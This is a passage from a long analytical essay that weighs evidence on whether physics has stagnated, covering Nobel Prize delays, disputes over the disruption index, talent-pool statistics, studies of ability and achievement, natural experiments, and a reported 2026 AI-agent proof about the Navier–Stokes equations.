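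The scores also depend on very few discoveries. Each decade has about ten prizes, so swapping a discovery that loses every comparison for one that wins every comparison raises the decade's score by ten percentage points. The Higgs mechanism of 1964 won its prize only in 2013, so the 1960s would have scored lower in a 2010 survey, which would have left it out. Later prizes for work from the 1980s could still raise that decade's score in the same way.

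Finally, the number of prizes is nearly fixed. Each year's prize can honour at most two contributions and three people (*Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, 2025). If physicists made ten times as many excellent discoveries, the number of prizes would hardly change. New Things Under the Sun replies that a committee choosing from a larger pool should find better winners, yet physicists rate the later winners lower. This is a good reply if the committee promptly honours the best recent work, but the committee has become much slower to honour discoveries.

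### The growing wait for a Nobel Prize

Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, measured the time between each prize-winning discovery and its prize.

| Share of prizes | Before 1940 | After 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, within 10 years of the discovery | 61% | 15% |
| Physics, more than 20 years after | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry, more than 20 years after | 15% | 52% |
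| Medicine, more than 20 years after | 24% | 49% |

In physics the wait has grown by about 1.2 percent a year, which doubles it every 58 years, compared with about 0.8 percent a year in the other two fields. The committee does not award prizes posthumously, and if these trends continued, the average winner in physics or chemistry would be older than the average human lifespan by the end of this century.

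Becattini and colleagues think breakthroughs in fundamental science have become rarer. They argue that longer lives, longer training and larger numbers of scientists should have affected all three Nobel science prizes about equally, so they cannot explain why the wait for a prize grew fastest in physics. But the British astrophysicist Martin Rees told Horgan (2014), in *Science Is Running Out of Things to Discover*, that the delay may reflect "a growing backlog of potential winners", because more people than ever have done work as good as that of most earlier winners.

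A backlog would produce a growing delay. If two discoveries a year deserve a prize and the committee honours one a year, oldest first, then after 40 years it will be honouring work that is 20 years old. A shortage of new discoveries could also lengthen the delay, because the committee would go back to older work it had passed over. We therefore cannot tell from the delay alone whether there is a backlog or a shortage.

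Becattini and colleagues offer two arguments against a backlog. First, the committee still honours some work quickly, such as graphene, which waited only six years. Second, if important discoveries had become more common, exceptional ones on the scale of relativity should have too, and the committee would hardly have made those wait. The second argument is stronger, but it assumes that exceptional discoveries come in a fixed proportion to merely important ones. Relativity changed the basic laws of physics, and a field could produce many excellent discoveries about materials or stars without changing those laws.

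Some of the delay has other causes. A theory needs experimental confirmation to win, as the physics blog 4gravitons points out, so Peter Higgs and François Englert had to wait for the Large Hadron Collider. The committee also has to choose an area of physics each year, according to *The Nobel prizes in physics for astrophysics and gravitation* (2021). Physics World used seven areas when it looked for a pattern in the awards. If the committee rotated evenly among them, each would get a turn once every seven years.

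Rees conceded that "there is indeed perhaps a lull in particle physics". He and the pessimists therefore disagree mainly about the rest of physics.

### The disruption index

Citations offer far more data than prizes. Wu, Wang and Evans used a citation measure called the disruption index to compare large and small teams. The index runs from −1, for a paper that everybody cites together with earlier work, to 1, for a paper that seems to have made earlier work unnecessary. Small changes in citation counts can alter the score a great deal.

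| Paper | Later papers citing only it (i) | Citing it and its references (j) | Citing only its references (k) | Score, (i − j) / (i + j + k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper with 18 citations | 14 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| The same paper, if its references were more popular | 14 | 4 | 32 | 0.2 |
| A paper with three citations | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| A paper with one citation and no recorded references | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

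In a 2023 *Nature* study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk found that average disruptiveness scores had fallen in every field. Physics World's *Progress could be slowing down in science and technology, finds study* reports that the physical sciences had the largest percentage decline, from 0.36 in 1945 to zero in 2010.

The last row of the table shows the weakness that critics noticed first. A paper without references scores exactly 1 as soon as anybody cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 in the 2023 data. A software fault had dropped them from the study's histograms but not from its averages. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 such papers from a second, openly available database that listed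 no references for them, and found that 93 did have references. Records of older papers are more often incomplete, so this error makes old science look disruptive. Excluding the papers that scored 1 almost eliminated the decline, but it also removed any that really were disruptive.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, blamed the second database. They found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including millions of editorials and obituaries and a children's book, *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*. The database used in the 2023 study contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and it had recorded the references correctly for 45 of them. Park and colleagues then repeated their analysis with the critics' correction for papers without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as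 the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

Both sides seem to be partly right. A fall of 0.082 is worth explaining, but it is less than a quarter of the 0.36 fall in the original averages for the physical sciences. The comparison is rough, because the smaller figure covers all fields and allows for other changes in citation habits. *Nature* published the critique and the reply together in August 2026. By then Holst and colleagues had changed their title to the softer claim that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, and Vincent Ginis, who led the work, had told his university, VUB, that the critique does not show science becoming more groundbreaking. According to The Economist, the two groups still dispute each other's use of the original data.

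Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, object to the index itself. The average paper listed 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. A paper with a longer list is more likely to cite a very highly cited work, which raises k and pushes the score towards zero, as in the second row of the table. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, illustrate this with two papers that differ only in how often later authors cite one of their references. The score is 0.69 with a citation rate typical of the 1980s and 0.45 with one typical of the 2000s. After allowing for longer reference lists, they found that disruptiveness rose very slightly between 2005 and 2015.

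Park and colleagues answer that scores also fall in a version of the index that leaves out k. With two co-authors, they make a broader case in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, most of which found a decline. They note that Petersen's 2025 data begin in 1995, after the steepest part of the fall. They also list studies that found declines without using citations, in cars, mobile phones, Brazilian dance music and Japanese woodblock prints.

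Wu and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the decline is real and not a quirk of citation data. But the agreement is also a reason to doubt that the decline reveals much about physics, because the first items in any growing collection have few predecessors to resemble. They may therefore look original whether they are woodblock prints or physics papers.

The index can also give implausible results. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, found in another study's data that 57.5 percent of papers from Iraq and 56 percent from Nigeria had positive scores, compared with 26.9 percent from China. They suspect that the index reflects citation habits, such as replacing international references with local ones. The Nobel-winning experiment on ultracold gas, which scored near the bottom, is a similar example from physics.

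The science journalist Max Kozlov reports that the number of highly disruptive studies stayed about the same while their share fell. Even if the index is reliable, then, it suggests that science produces about as many breakthroughs as before, among a much larger number of ordinary papers.

### When the slowdown began

The evidence also disagrees about the date.

| Evidence | When the decline appears |
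|---|---|
| Survey of physicists | After the 1930s, with a recovery in the 1960s |
| Disruption index | From 1945, where the data start, and fastest before 1970 |
| Delay in Nobel prizes | Gradually over the twentieth century |
| Critics of the foundations of physics | From the mid-1970s |

The disruption index does not measure the discovery of basic laws, since the dates of its decline are hard to reconcile with the history of physics. Wu and colleagues list one study of 647,000 papers from the American Physical Society's journals that also dates the decline to the 1940s. Yet physicists built the Standard Model, their greatest success since quantum mechanics, between 1954 and 1973, when the index was falling fastest.

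Critics of foundational physics usually date its slowdown to the mid-1970s because the last theoretical step in the Standard Model came in 1973. Hossenfelder, who blames theorists' methods, complained in 2018 that they had been doing the same thing for 40 years. The mid-1970s date fits the record much better than 1950, and it weakens the argument in *Against Intelligence*, which counts the growth in talent from 1950. At the growth rates Price and Gastfriend estimated, the number of scientists rose about fifteenfold between 1950 and 2018 but only about fivefold between 1975 and 2018.

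Could the halt since then be bad luck? Between 1900 and 1973 physicists changed the basic laws about six times, with special relativity, general relativity, quantum mechanics, quantum electrodynamics, the united theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces, and the theory of the strong force. At the same rate, the 53 years since 1973 should have brought about 4.4 more changes. If such changes come at random, the chance of none is

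e^(−4.4) ≈ 0.012

or about 1 percent. If the discovery of neutrino mass counts as a change in the laws, the question becomes how likely it was to get one change or none, and the answer is about 7 percent.

Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, if the earlier rate was normal. But those 73 years may have been exceptional, since Maxwell's theory was perhaps the only change on this scale in the two centuries before 1900. Richard Feynman expected the exceptional period to end. Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* quotes him in 1967 comparing the discovery of the fundamental laws to the discovery of America: "you only discover it once". Physicists didn't yet have a working theory of the strong force, so the end was a little further off than he may have thought. They still lack a quantum theory of gravity and an explanation of dark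 matter. But a slowdown would be natural if they already knew most of the laws within reach of experiment.

### The rest of physics

Outside the foundations, it is hard to find a halt at any date since 1950.

| Field | Achievement | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter | The quantum Hall effect, in which the electrical resistance of a thin layer takes only certain exact values | 1980 |
| Condensed matter | Superconductors that work at much higher temperatures than earlier ones | 1986 |
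| Optics | Lasers that cool atoms to within a thousandth of a degree of absolute zero | 1985 |
| Optics | Light pulses short enough to follow the movement of electrons | 2001 |
| Astrophysics | A planet orbiting a sun-like star | 1995 |
| Astrophysics | An image of the shadow of a black hole | 2019 |
| Quantum information | A way to send secret keys that exposes any eavesdropper | 1984 |
| Quantum information | A method by which a quantum computer could quickly factor large numbers | 1994 |

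Some of these achievements opened new areas of research. Astronomers now know of more than 6,000 planets around other stars. The best clocks that use cold atoms and lasers would gain or lose less than a second over the age of the universe. Quantum information, which uses quantum effects to process or send data, hardly existed as a field in 1975.

Horgan accepts that physicists have kept making discoveries, but thinks almost all of them belong to what Kuhn called normal science. In 2014 he wrote that the physics prizes of recent decades had honoured new technologies or contributions to long-established theories, with the one exception of the accelerating expansion of the universe. A sceptic could add the 2024 prize, which went to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that enabled "machine learning with artificial neural networks" (physics.info, *People in Physics*). That could mean that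 the committee is short of discoveries about nature, or that ideas from physics have become useful in more places.

Horgan's description is mostly accurate, but it understates how surprising such work can be. The condensed matter theorist Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that knowing the laws for single particles is not enough to work out how large numbers of them will behave. The superconductors discovered in 1986 illustrate his point. Physicists had known the equations for electrons for sixty years, yet the discovery astonished them, and they have argued about the explanation ever since.

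None of this proves that physics outside the foundations has sped up. A list of successes doesn't give a rate of progress, and somebody could compile an equally impressive list for 1900 to 1950.

### Which claim survives

Physics as a whole has not stagnated. Physicists publish far more than they did in 1950, and they have continued to make major discoveries in most fields. The survey suggests that those discoveries became less important on average, but it ends before 1990 and favours basic laws.

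The claim that each physicist now contributes less is much safer, because it does not depend on a precise measure. There are at least 20 times as many physicists as in 1950, so they would need to make at least 20 times as many discoveries of the same importance each year to keep output per physicist steady. Even if they made five times as many, output per physicist would have fallen by at least three-quarters. Rees's backlog would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

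Theoretical progress in the foundations of physics has nearly stopped since the mid-1970s, and even Rees concedes part of this. Experimenters have done better, finding neutrino mass, the Higgs boson and gravitational waves, but only neutrino mass required a change to the Standard Model.

*Against Intelligence* combines the last two claims. It takes its growth figures from science as a whole but its evidence of stagnation from the search for basic laws, which involves only a minority of physicists. A fair comparison would set progress on basic laws against the much smaller number of people who work on them. Alternatively, it could set the growth of the whole profession against everything the profession has discovered, which would show diminishing returns but no stagnation.

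## Whether the supply of talent grew, and what ability contributes

The fall in output per physicist counts against the importance of intelligence only if the extra physicists were about as able as the earlier ones. *Against Intelligence* makes the stronger assumption that the people at the top are now much smarter, which simple statistics can test.

### The best of a larger pool

Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution, the bell curve that test designers use for IQ. About two-thirds of people then lie within one standard deviation of the average, and on most IQ scales a standard deviation is 15 points. In a pool of n people, the ablest should stand roughly at the height z that only one person in n exceeds:

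P(Z > z) = 1/n

| Size of the pool | Height of the best person, in standard deviations above average | People more than 4.5 standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 4.5 | 1 |
| 3 million | 5.0 | 10 |
| 30 million | 5.4 | 100 |
| 300 million | 5.8 | 1,000 |

A pool a hundred times larger has a hundred times as many people above any given level of ability. But its most able member is only 0.9 standard deviations, or about 13 IQ points, above the smaller pool's, because people become rarer at an increasing rate as ability rises.

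Thirteen points is the difference between an average person and someone who scores higher than about 80 percent of people. How much it would matter at the top of physics depends on how quickly achievement rises with ability. If each standard deviation of ability doubled what a physicist could achieve, the best person in the larger pool would achieve 1.9 times as much as the best in the smaller one. If each standard deviation multiplied achievement by ten, the best person in the larger pool would achieve about 8 times as much. Nobody has measured how quickly achievement rises at such high levels of ability. Test publishers usually calibrate an IQ test on a few thousand people, and a group of that size will almost never include anyone 4.5 standard deviations above the average.

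If the larger pool is a hundred times the size of the old one and otherwise similar, its hundredth-best member should be about as able as the old pool's best, whether or not ability follows a bell curve. So if Einstein was the ablest of 300,000, there should be about a hundred people of his ability among 30 million. That is a real increase in talent, and sceptics can fairly ask what those hundred people have been doing. But we can learn little about a mind far beyond Einstein's from having more people of his ability.

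The hundredfold figure is doubtful. There were roughly 20,000 physicists in 1950. If only 300,000 people in the world could realistically have become scientists, one in fifteen was already a physicist. Physicists were a small minority of scientists, so a large share of potential scientists would already have been working in science. A pool of three million is more plausible. Growth from three million to 30 million is only tenfold, and it raises the highest IQ in the pool by about six points.

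People in the old system also made some effort to find exceptional outsiders. Michael Faraday, a blacksmith's son with little schooling, became one of the most famous scientists in Britain. Many others like him certainly went undiscovered, but the great scientists of the period were not a random sample of the rich.

### Prolific authors

A larger pool helps physics only if able people from it become physicists. Two old rules about publishing suggest that the most productive part of a profession grows more slowly than the whole.

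In 1926 Alfred Lotka, an American statistician, counted how many papers individual authors had written in chemistry and physics. He found that the number of authors who wrote n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n². For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Derek de Solla Price later proposed a simpler rule, that the number of authors who write half of all papers is the square root of the total number of authors. In a field of 100 authors, ten would write half the papers.

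| Authors in the field | Authors who write half the papers, by Price's rule | The same, by Lotka's law |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 850 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | about 29,000 |
| Increase: 100 times | 10 times | 34 times |

The figures for Lotka's law assume that it applies to every author, including the most prolific, who writes about 80 papers in the smaller field and 800 in the larger. Price thought that his rule followed from Lotka's law, but the two give very different answers. Lotka's law has generally fitted publication records better, so people who cite Price's rule to show that growth adds almost nobody important are probably exaggerating.

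Both rules describe how papers are distributed among the scientists in a field, not how able those scientists are. The distribution could be just as uneven among equally able scientists, because one who succeeds early gets grants and students, which lead to more papers. Merton called this the Matthew effect. Even by Price's rule, the productive core grows tenfold, so the rules cannot explain why a larger profession would discover less.

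### Falling average ability

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, tried to estimate whether the newcomers were less able, looking at American research as a whole. They found that the number of researchers in the United States rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, while their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent over that period. An appendix to the latest version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), puts the fall at 52.6 percent between 1960 and 2021, with a margin of error of a few percentage points.

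Ekerdt and Wu cannot observe ability, so they infer it from pay. In their model, people decide whether to go to college, and graduates then choose between research and other work based on what each offers. If expansion brings weaker people into research, researchers' pay should become more unequal, and it has. The people closest to leaving research should also be weaker than the rest, and surveys that followed the same graduates over several years show that researchers who left had been earning less than those who stayed.

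Almost all of the estimated decline comes from the growth of college education. A smaller share of graduates now goes into research than in 1960, which by itself would have raised the average slightly. But the number of graduates has grown so much that the typical graduate is less exceptional than before.

Other evidence supports this conclusion. Young people in two large American surveys, begun in 1979 and 1997, took the same kind of aptitude test. Those who became scientists or engineers had lower and more varied scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores hardly changed. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu warn that less experience and the growing burden of knowledge could each explain part of this gap. In Denmark, the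 average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially after the government expanded doctoral places in 2002.

The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. Pay has become more unequal in many American occupations since 1960, for reasons that include technology and changes in how firms reward their best people. The model holds the underlying spread of ability fixed and attributes much of the widening in pay to weaker recruits. Ekerdt and Wu checked whether the widening came from older researchers still earning from past successes, and found that pay had spread out just as much among those under 35.

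The average ability in a profession can fall even if all its most able people remain. Suppose a profession that used to take the most able person in every 1,000 starts taking the top five. If ability follows a bell curve, the profession's average drops from 3.4 to 2.9 standard deviations above the population's, although everyone from the original group is still there. Total ability can also rise as the average falls. If American research had six times as many researchers as in 1960, with 51 percent of the average ability, its total ability would be about three times as high.

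The economists found that discoveries get harder to find, but if output per researcher fell partly because recruits were weaker, harder problems account for less of the fall. Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 figures lower the exponent β in the economists' equation from about 1.8 to about 1. The sceptics' argument is also somewhat weaker, because research gained much less ability than the number of people suggests.

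Physics may differ from research in general, because most of the researchers in these data are engineers, computer specialists or scientists in other fields. The number of physicists in the world has grown 20- to 50-fold since 1950. If the talent pool grew a hundredfold, physics now takes a smaller share of it and could be more selective. If the pool grew only tenfold, physics takes a larger share, and the average ability of physicists has probably fallen. There is less reason to expect a decline in the United States after about 1970, when the number of new physics doctorates there stopped growing.

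### Talent that never reached science

*Against Intelligence* says that virtually everyone with the aptitude for science can now enter it. One way to check this is to look at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Contestants all attempt the same six problems, worth seven points each, so their scores can be compared across countries.

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced the careers of all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, and their work received 56 percent fewer citations. They were also 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in mathematics, and about half as likely to earn one at a leading university.

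Some contestants from poorer countries may have preferred other careers, either because they entered the contest mainly to win a university place or because they needed a job that paid well at once. But Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that medallists from poorer countries had moved more often into other academic subjects or prominent jobs in industry. The simplest explanation is that worse universities and a lack of money kept some of these contestants out of research. If all the contestants had published at the rate of those from rich countries, they would have written about 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations.

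That gain is modest because it concerns only teenagers who had already reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but won 64 percent of the gold medals, so a person born in one was roughly ten times as likely to win gold as a person born elsewhere. Every country may send only six contestants whatever its population, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, so the comparison is unfair to large countries. Still, Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo had never sent anyone by the time of the research, and only a tenth of the contestants in 2018 were female.

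Rich countries lose talent as well. In the United States, children from the richest 1 percent of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half, according to Bell and colleagues' *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019). Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explain less than a third of the gap between children from richer and poorer families. The talent pool has grown a great deal since 1950, though the part that science uses has grown less.

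### Leaving particle physics

Physics can also lose people it has already attracted. Adam Falkowski, a particle physicist in Paris, told Wolchover that he has watched talented young researchers move to other fields or jobs in data science. He was not sure that experimental particle physics was getting "the best of the best," because any reward is so distant. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic left physics for AI because he expected faster progress there.

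Cari Cesarotti, a theorist at CERN, was still at school when the Higgs boson was discovered. People told her that particle physics was dead and that she should choose something else. She says the field has shrunk as students and hiring committees have looked elsewhere. She calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a field that drives away talented people is less likely to solve its problems.

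The National Academies report that American universities awarded 9,296 bachelor's degrees in physics in 2019–2020, at the end of a decade of growth, but only 8,295 three years later. They also expect the number of 18-year-olds to fall, and they say that policy changes are discouraging students from abroad. However, these degree counts do not show whether the ablest students are the ones who are missing.

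The departures from particle physics are recent, and most of the evidence for them comes from interviews. They cannot have caused a halt in fundamental theory that began in the mid-1970s, when the subject still had great prestige. More probably, the halt caused the departures. If so, the loss of talent explains only part of today's lack of progress, but it could slow a recovery.

### The genius boom that nobody noticed

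If average intelligence had risen, the most intelligent people would have been more intelligent too, even without a larger pool. IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. The political scientist James Flynn documented this trend, now known as the Flynn effect, in *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987).

Flynn's most striking figures came from the Netherlands, where the army gave nearly all young men the same test of abstract reasoning. Their average score rose by about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size increases the share of people with IQs above 150 from one in 2,300 to one in 44. Flynn argued that so many more geniuses should have produced "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked", but he found no sign that anyone there had noticed one.

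A sceptic can take this as further evidence that intelligence contributes little to discovery. Flynn concluded instead that the tests measure an abstract problem-solving skill that is only weakly connected with intelligence. Scores rose most on puzzles with shapes and patterns and much less on vocabulary and arithmetic. A person used to thinking in abstract categories will do better on such puzzles without necessarily being better at physics.

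Top scores may also have risen less than the average. Teasdale and Owen (1989) found that the gains among Danish conscripts were concentrated in the lower half, while the share with very high scores hardly changed. Better schooling and nutrition would have this effect if the most able people usually had both already. But Wai and Putallaz (2011) found gains among the top 5 percent of American students, so the Danish pattern may not hold everywhere.

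Flynn's evidence is therefore more about test scores than about intelligence. If intelligence itself rose, including among the most able people, the gains are a serious problem for anyone who thinks that ability limits discovery. But the gains may instead reflect familiarity with a kind of puzzle, in which case we can't infer from them what abler physicists would do. Comparing IQ scores from 1950 and today thus cannot prove that today's physicists are cleverer.

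### Does ability predict achievement?

Test scores are more informative within a single generation. In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which gave the SAT, an exam for university applicants, to American children aged about 12. Camilla Benbow and David Lubinski later ran the study and followed the participants into middle age.

*Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) reported on 320 people who, before the age of 13, had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning. By the age of 38, 44 percent of them had a doctorate, compared with about 2 percent of the American population. Part of this gap must come from advantages other than ability. Families who enter a child for such a test tend to value education, and a child whom adults have called exceptional may receive more help.

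Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) made a fairer comparison, between people with the same highest degree. All 1,586 participants were in the top 1 percent in mathematics. Within each degree group, those with higher scores at age 13 were more likely to have published a scientific paper or obtained a patent. This is good evidence against the popular idea that extra ability makes no difference above some threshold. But a single paper or patent is a low standard, and the study cannot show who will discover a law of nature.

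The olympiad results extend the pattern to people with even rarer ability. Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point a contestant scored was associated with 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted success better than points on the easy ones. Gold medallists who took a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. That ratio is imprecise because fewer than a dozen of the contestants won the medal.

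Medals might help a career by impressing universities. The olympiad coach Evan Chen, who posts online as vEnhance, points out that the same research tested this. A contestant who misses gold by one point is nearly as good as one who just reaches it, but can't put "gold" on an application. The better medal made no difference to whether people became mathematicians or how much they published.

Good training is another possible cause, because high scorers tend to get into the best universities. *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?* (Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison, 2026) found that economists with doctorates from top American departments published 60 to 75 percent more, weighted by impact, than comparable graduates of other departments. If training does as much in mathematics, it could explain a good part of the ordinary differences in output. It could hardly explain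 the fiftyfold difference in Fields Medals, since the comparison group had also attended the best departments.

Olympiad scores also reflect years of practice, and Agarwal and Gaule do not try to separate practice from inborn ability. Mathematicians can also win a Fields Medal without having won an olympiad medal. According to Epoch AI, at least a third of Fields medallists had won one, so up to two-thirds may not have.

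Most young men in Finland take the army's entrance tests, so the test-takers are not a group selected for talent. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) linked their scores to patents and family income. Men who did better at reasoning about shapes were more likely to become inventors, even when compared with brothers close in age, so family wealth cannot be the whole explanation. But Agarwal and Gaule describe the correlation as relatively weak. Most able men never invent anything, and many patents cover small improvements that do not require exceptional ability.

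In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them for life. None won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom Terman's team had tested and turned down, both won the prize in physics. These two cases show that a cut-off on one childhood test can miss the people a science most needs, but they don't show that ability is unimportant, since both men were obviously very able.

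Overall, this research suggests that ability matters, even among people who are already exceptional. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where equipment hardly limits anyone. But the research compares individuals, and a person can win a prize for a discovery that somebody else would have made a month later. To find out whether science as a whole gains from more talent, researchers need cases in which the supply of talent suddenly changed.

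### Dismissed scientists and bombed buildings

A few historical events were natural experiments, meaning that they changed one cause much as an experimenter would. In 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from universities. Some departments lost many of their best people and others lost nobody, depending mainly on whom they happened to employ. Between 1942 and 1945 Allied bombing destroyed the buildings of some departments but not others.

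*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares how the dismissal of scientists and the bombing of facilities affected physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria. It measures each department's output in standard deviations, so the effects of the two losses can be compared.

| Loss | Short-run fall in output | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The fall persisted |
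| 10 percent of buildings and equipment | 0.05 standard deviations | The department recovered |

Losing scientists did four times as much damage as losing the same proportion of buildings, and the departments that lost them had still not recovered decades later. Dismissing star scientists did the most harm. Bombed departments could rebuild once they had money, but even with money, Göttingen did not get back the people who had made it a centre of quantum physics.

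This is the best evidence against a simple version of the apparatus view. It shows that a small number of people can make a large difference, and that governments cannot easily replace them. But it does not isolate the effect of raw intelligence. The dismissed scientists also took their knowledge, contacts and ability to attract good students and colleagues, so a newcomer with the same IQ would not have been an equal replacement.

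The result also describes departments rather than science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work in Britain or the United States, so other countries gained part of what Germany lost. Physics in the 1930s also needed much less equipment than particle physics does now, so the bombed buildings held far less than a modern particle physics laboratory does.

More recent laboratory accidents had a different effect. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) summarises research on explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting drop in output. The two results are compatible if ordinary buildings are easy to replace but instruments that took years to develop are not. The accidents may be the better guide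 for the foundations of physics, which depend on specialised instruments.

### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union provided the opposite experiment by suddenly increasing the supply of talent. Before then, Soviet mathematicians had worked largely apart from Western ones and become especially strong in certain subjects, such as differential equations. After 1992 more than a thousand of them emigrated, and about a third settled in the United States. Many were outstanding, and they needed little equipment, so American mathematics should have surged if a shortage of able people had been holding it back.

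*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares American mathematicians who worked on the Soviet specialities with those who worked on other subjects. After Soviet mathematicians immigrated, the first group published less than the second. Its members also became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The immigrants' own work roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output had grown much.

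The likely reason is that the number of university posts hardly changed. A department that hired a Soviet mathematician usually did not hire an American, and leading journals had limited space. This supports the view that organisation limits progress, and it fits Goodstein's account of American physics, in which the number of jobs set the size of the profession.

This result is weaker evidence that talent adds nothing. When journals have limited space, the number of papers cannot rise much even if the mathematics improves. The immigrants were also already doing mathematics before they moved, so the move changed where they worked more than it changed the world's supply of mathematicians. And even if they were more able on average than the Americans they displaced, they were not much better than the best mathematicians already in the country.

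Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, studied chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. American patenting rose by 31 percent in the refugees' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from Americans who were new to those fields. These able newcomers created work for other people, whereas those who arrived sixty years later competed with them for a fixed number of jobs.

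## What artificial intelligence has done for mathematics and physics so far

AI has come closer to giving fields a new kind of ability than the dismissals of the 1930s or the emigration of Soviet mathematicians, which only moved able people from one place to another. In 2025 and 2026 the ability to solve hard technical problems became easy to obtain, while the apparatus of physics hardly changed and the largest collider shut down for its upgrade. Subjects that consist almost entirely of thinking should have advanced much faster if ability limits discovery, and physics should have lagged behind them if it is limited by apparatus.

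AI's results in mathematics and physics do not isolate the effect of raw intelligence, because AI systems also have knowledge from much of the scientific literature and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can write a proof in a programming language called Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, so readers can know that the theorem is true without trusting the author or even understanding the argument.

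The first famous problem solved in the autumn of 2026 concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid treated as continuous rather than as separate molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody could say whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, evens out the motion, but it might not always stop the speed from growing without limit. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question of smoothness one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

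On 8 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a proof that viscosity can fail to keep a fluid's speed finite. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that begins at rest. A smooth force stirs it into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it speeds up. The speed becomes infinite in a finite time, although the total energy stays finite. The hard part was to make the fluid's own motion cause the breakdown, without an infinite push from outside. Several terms in the equations grow without limit, and they have to cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth.

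OpenAI began work on 1 September with an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its leading public model that month. It ran the model as agents that could use tools, such as a program interpreter, and message one another. Some groups looked for a proof that flows stay smooth, and others for a counterexample. Nearly a hundred agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours, showing that a fluid with no viscosity can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from other problems, gave them this solution and passed the most useful ideas from each group to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean.

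The use of 10,000 agents does not seem to explain this result by itself. The easier problem took only about 5,000 agent-hours, roughly what one mathematician works in two and a half years, and specialists had spent far longer on it. The agents may have needed less time partly because they write much faster than people. For Navier–Stokes they produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), equivalent to about a hundred novels each if they shared the work equally. A run with 10,000 copies of an older model would have helped to separate the effect of the model's ability from that of the number of agents, but OpenAI reports none.

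These results also partly support the view that organisation determines the pace of scientific progress. OpenAI could reassign its whole workforce overnight and make every group read the others' best ideas, which no university can do.

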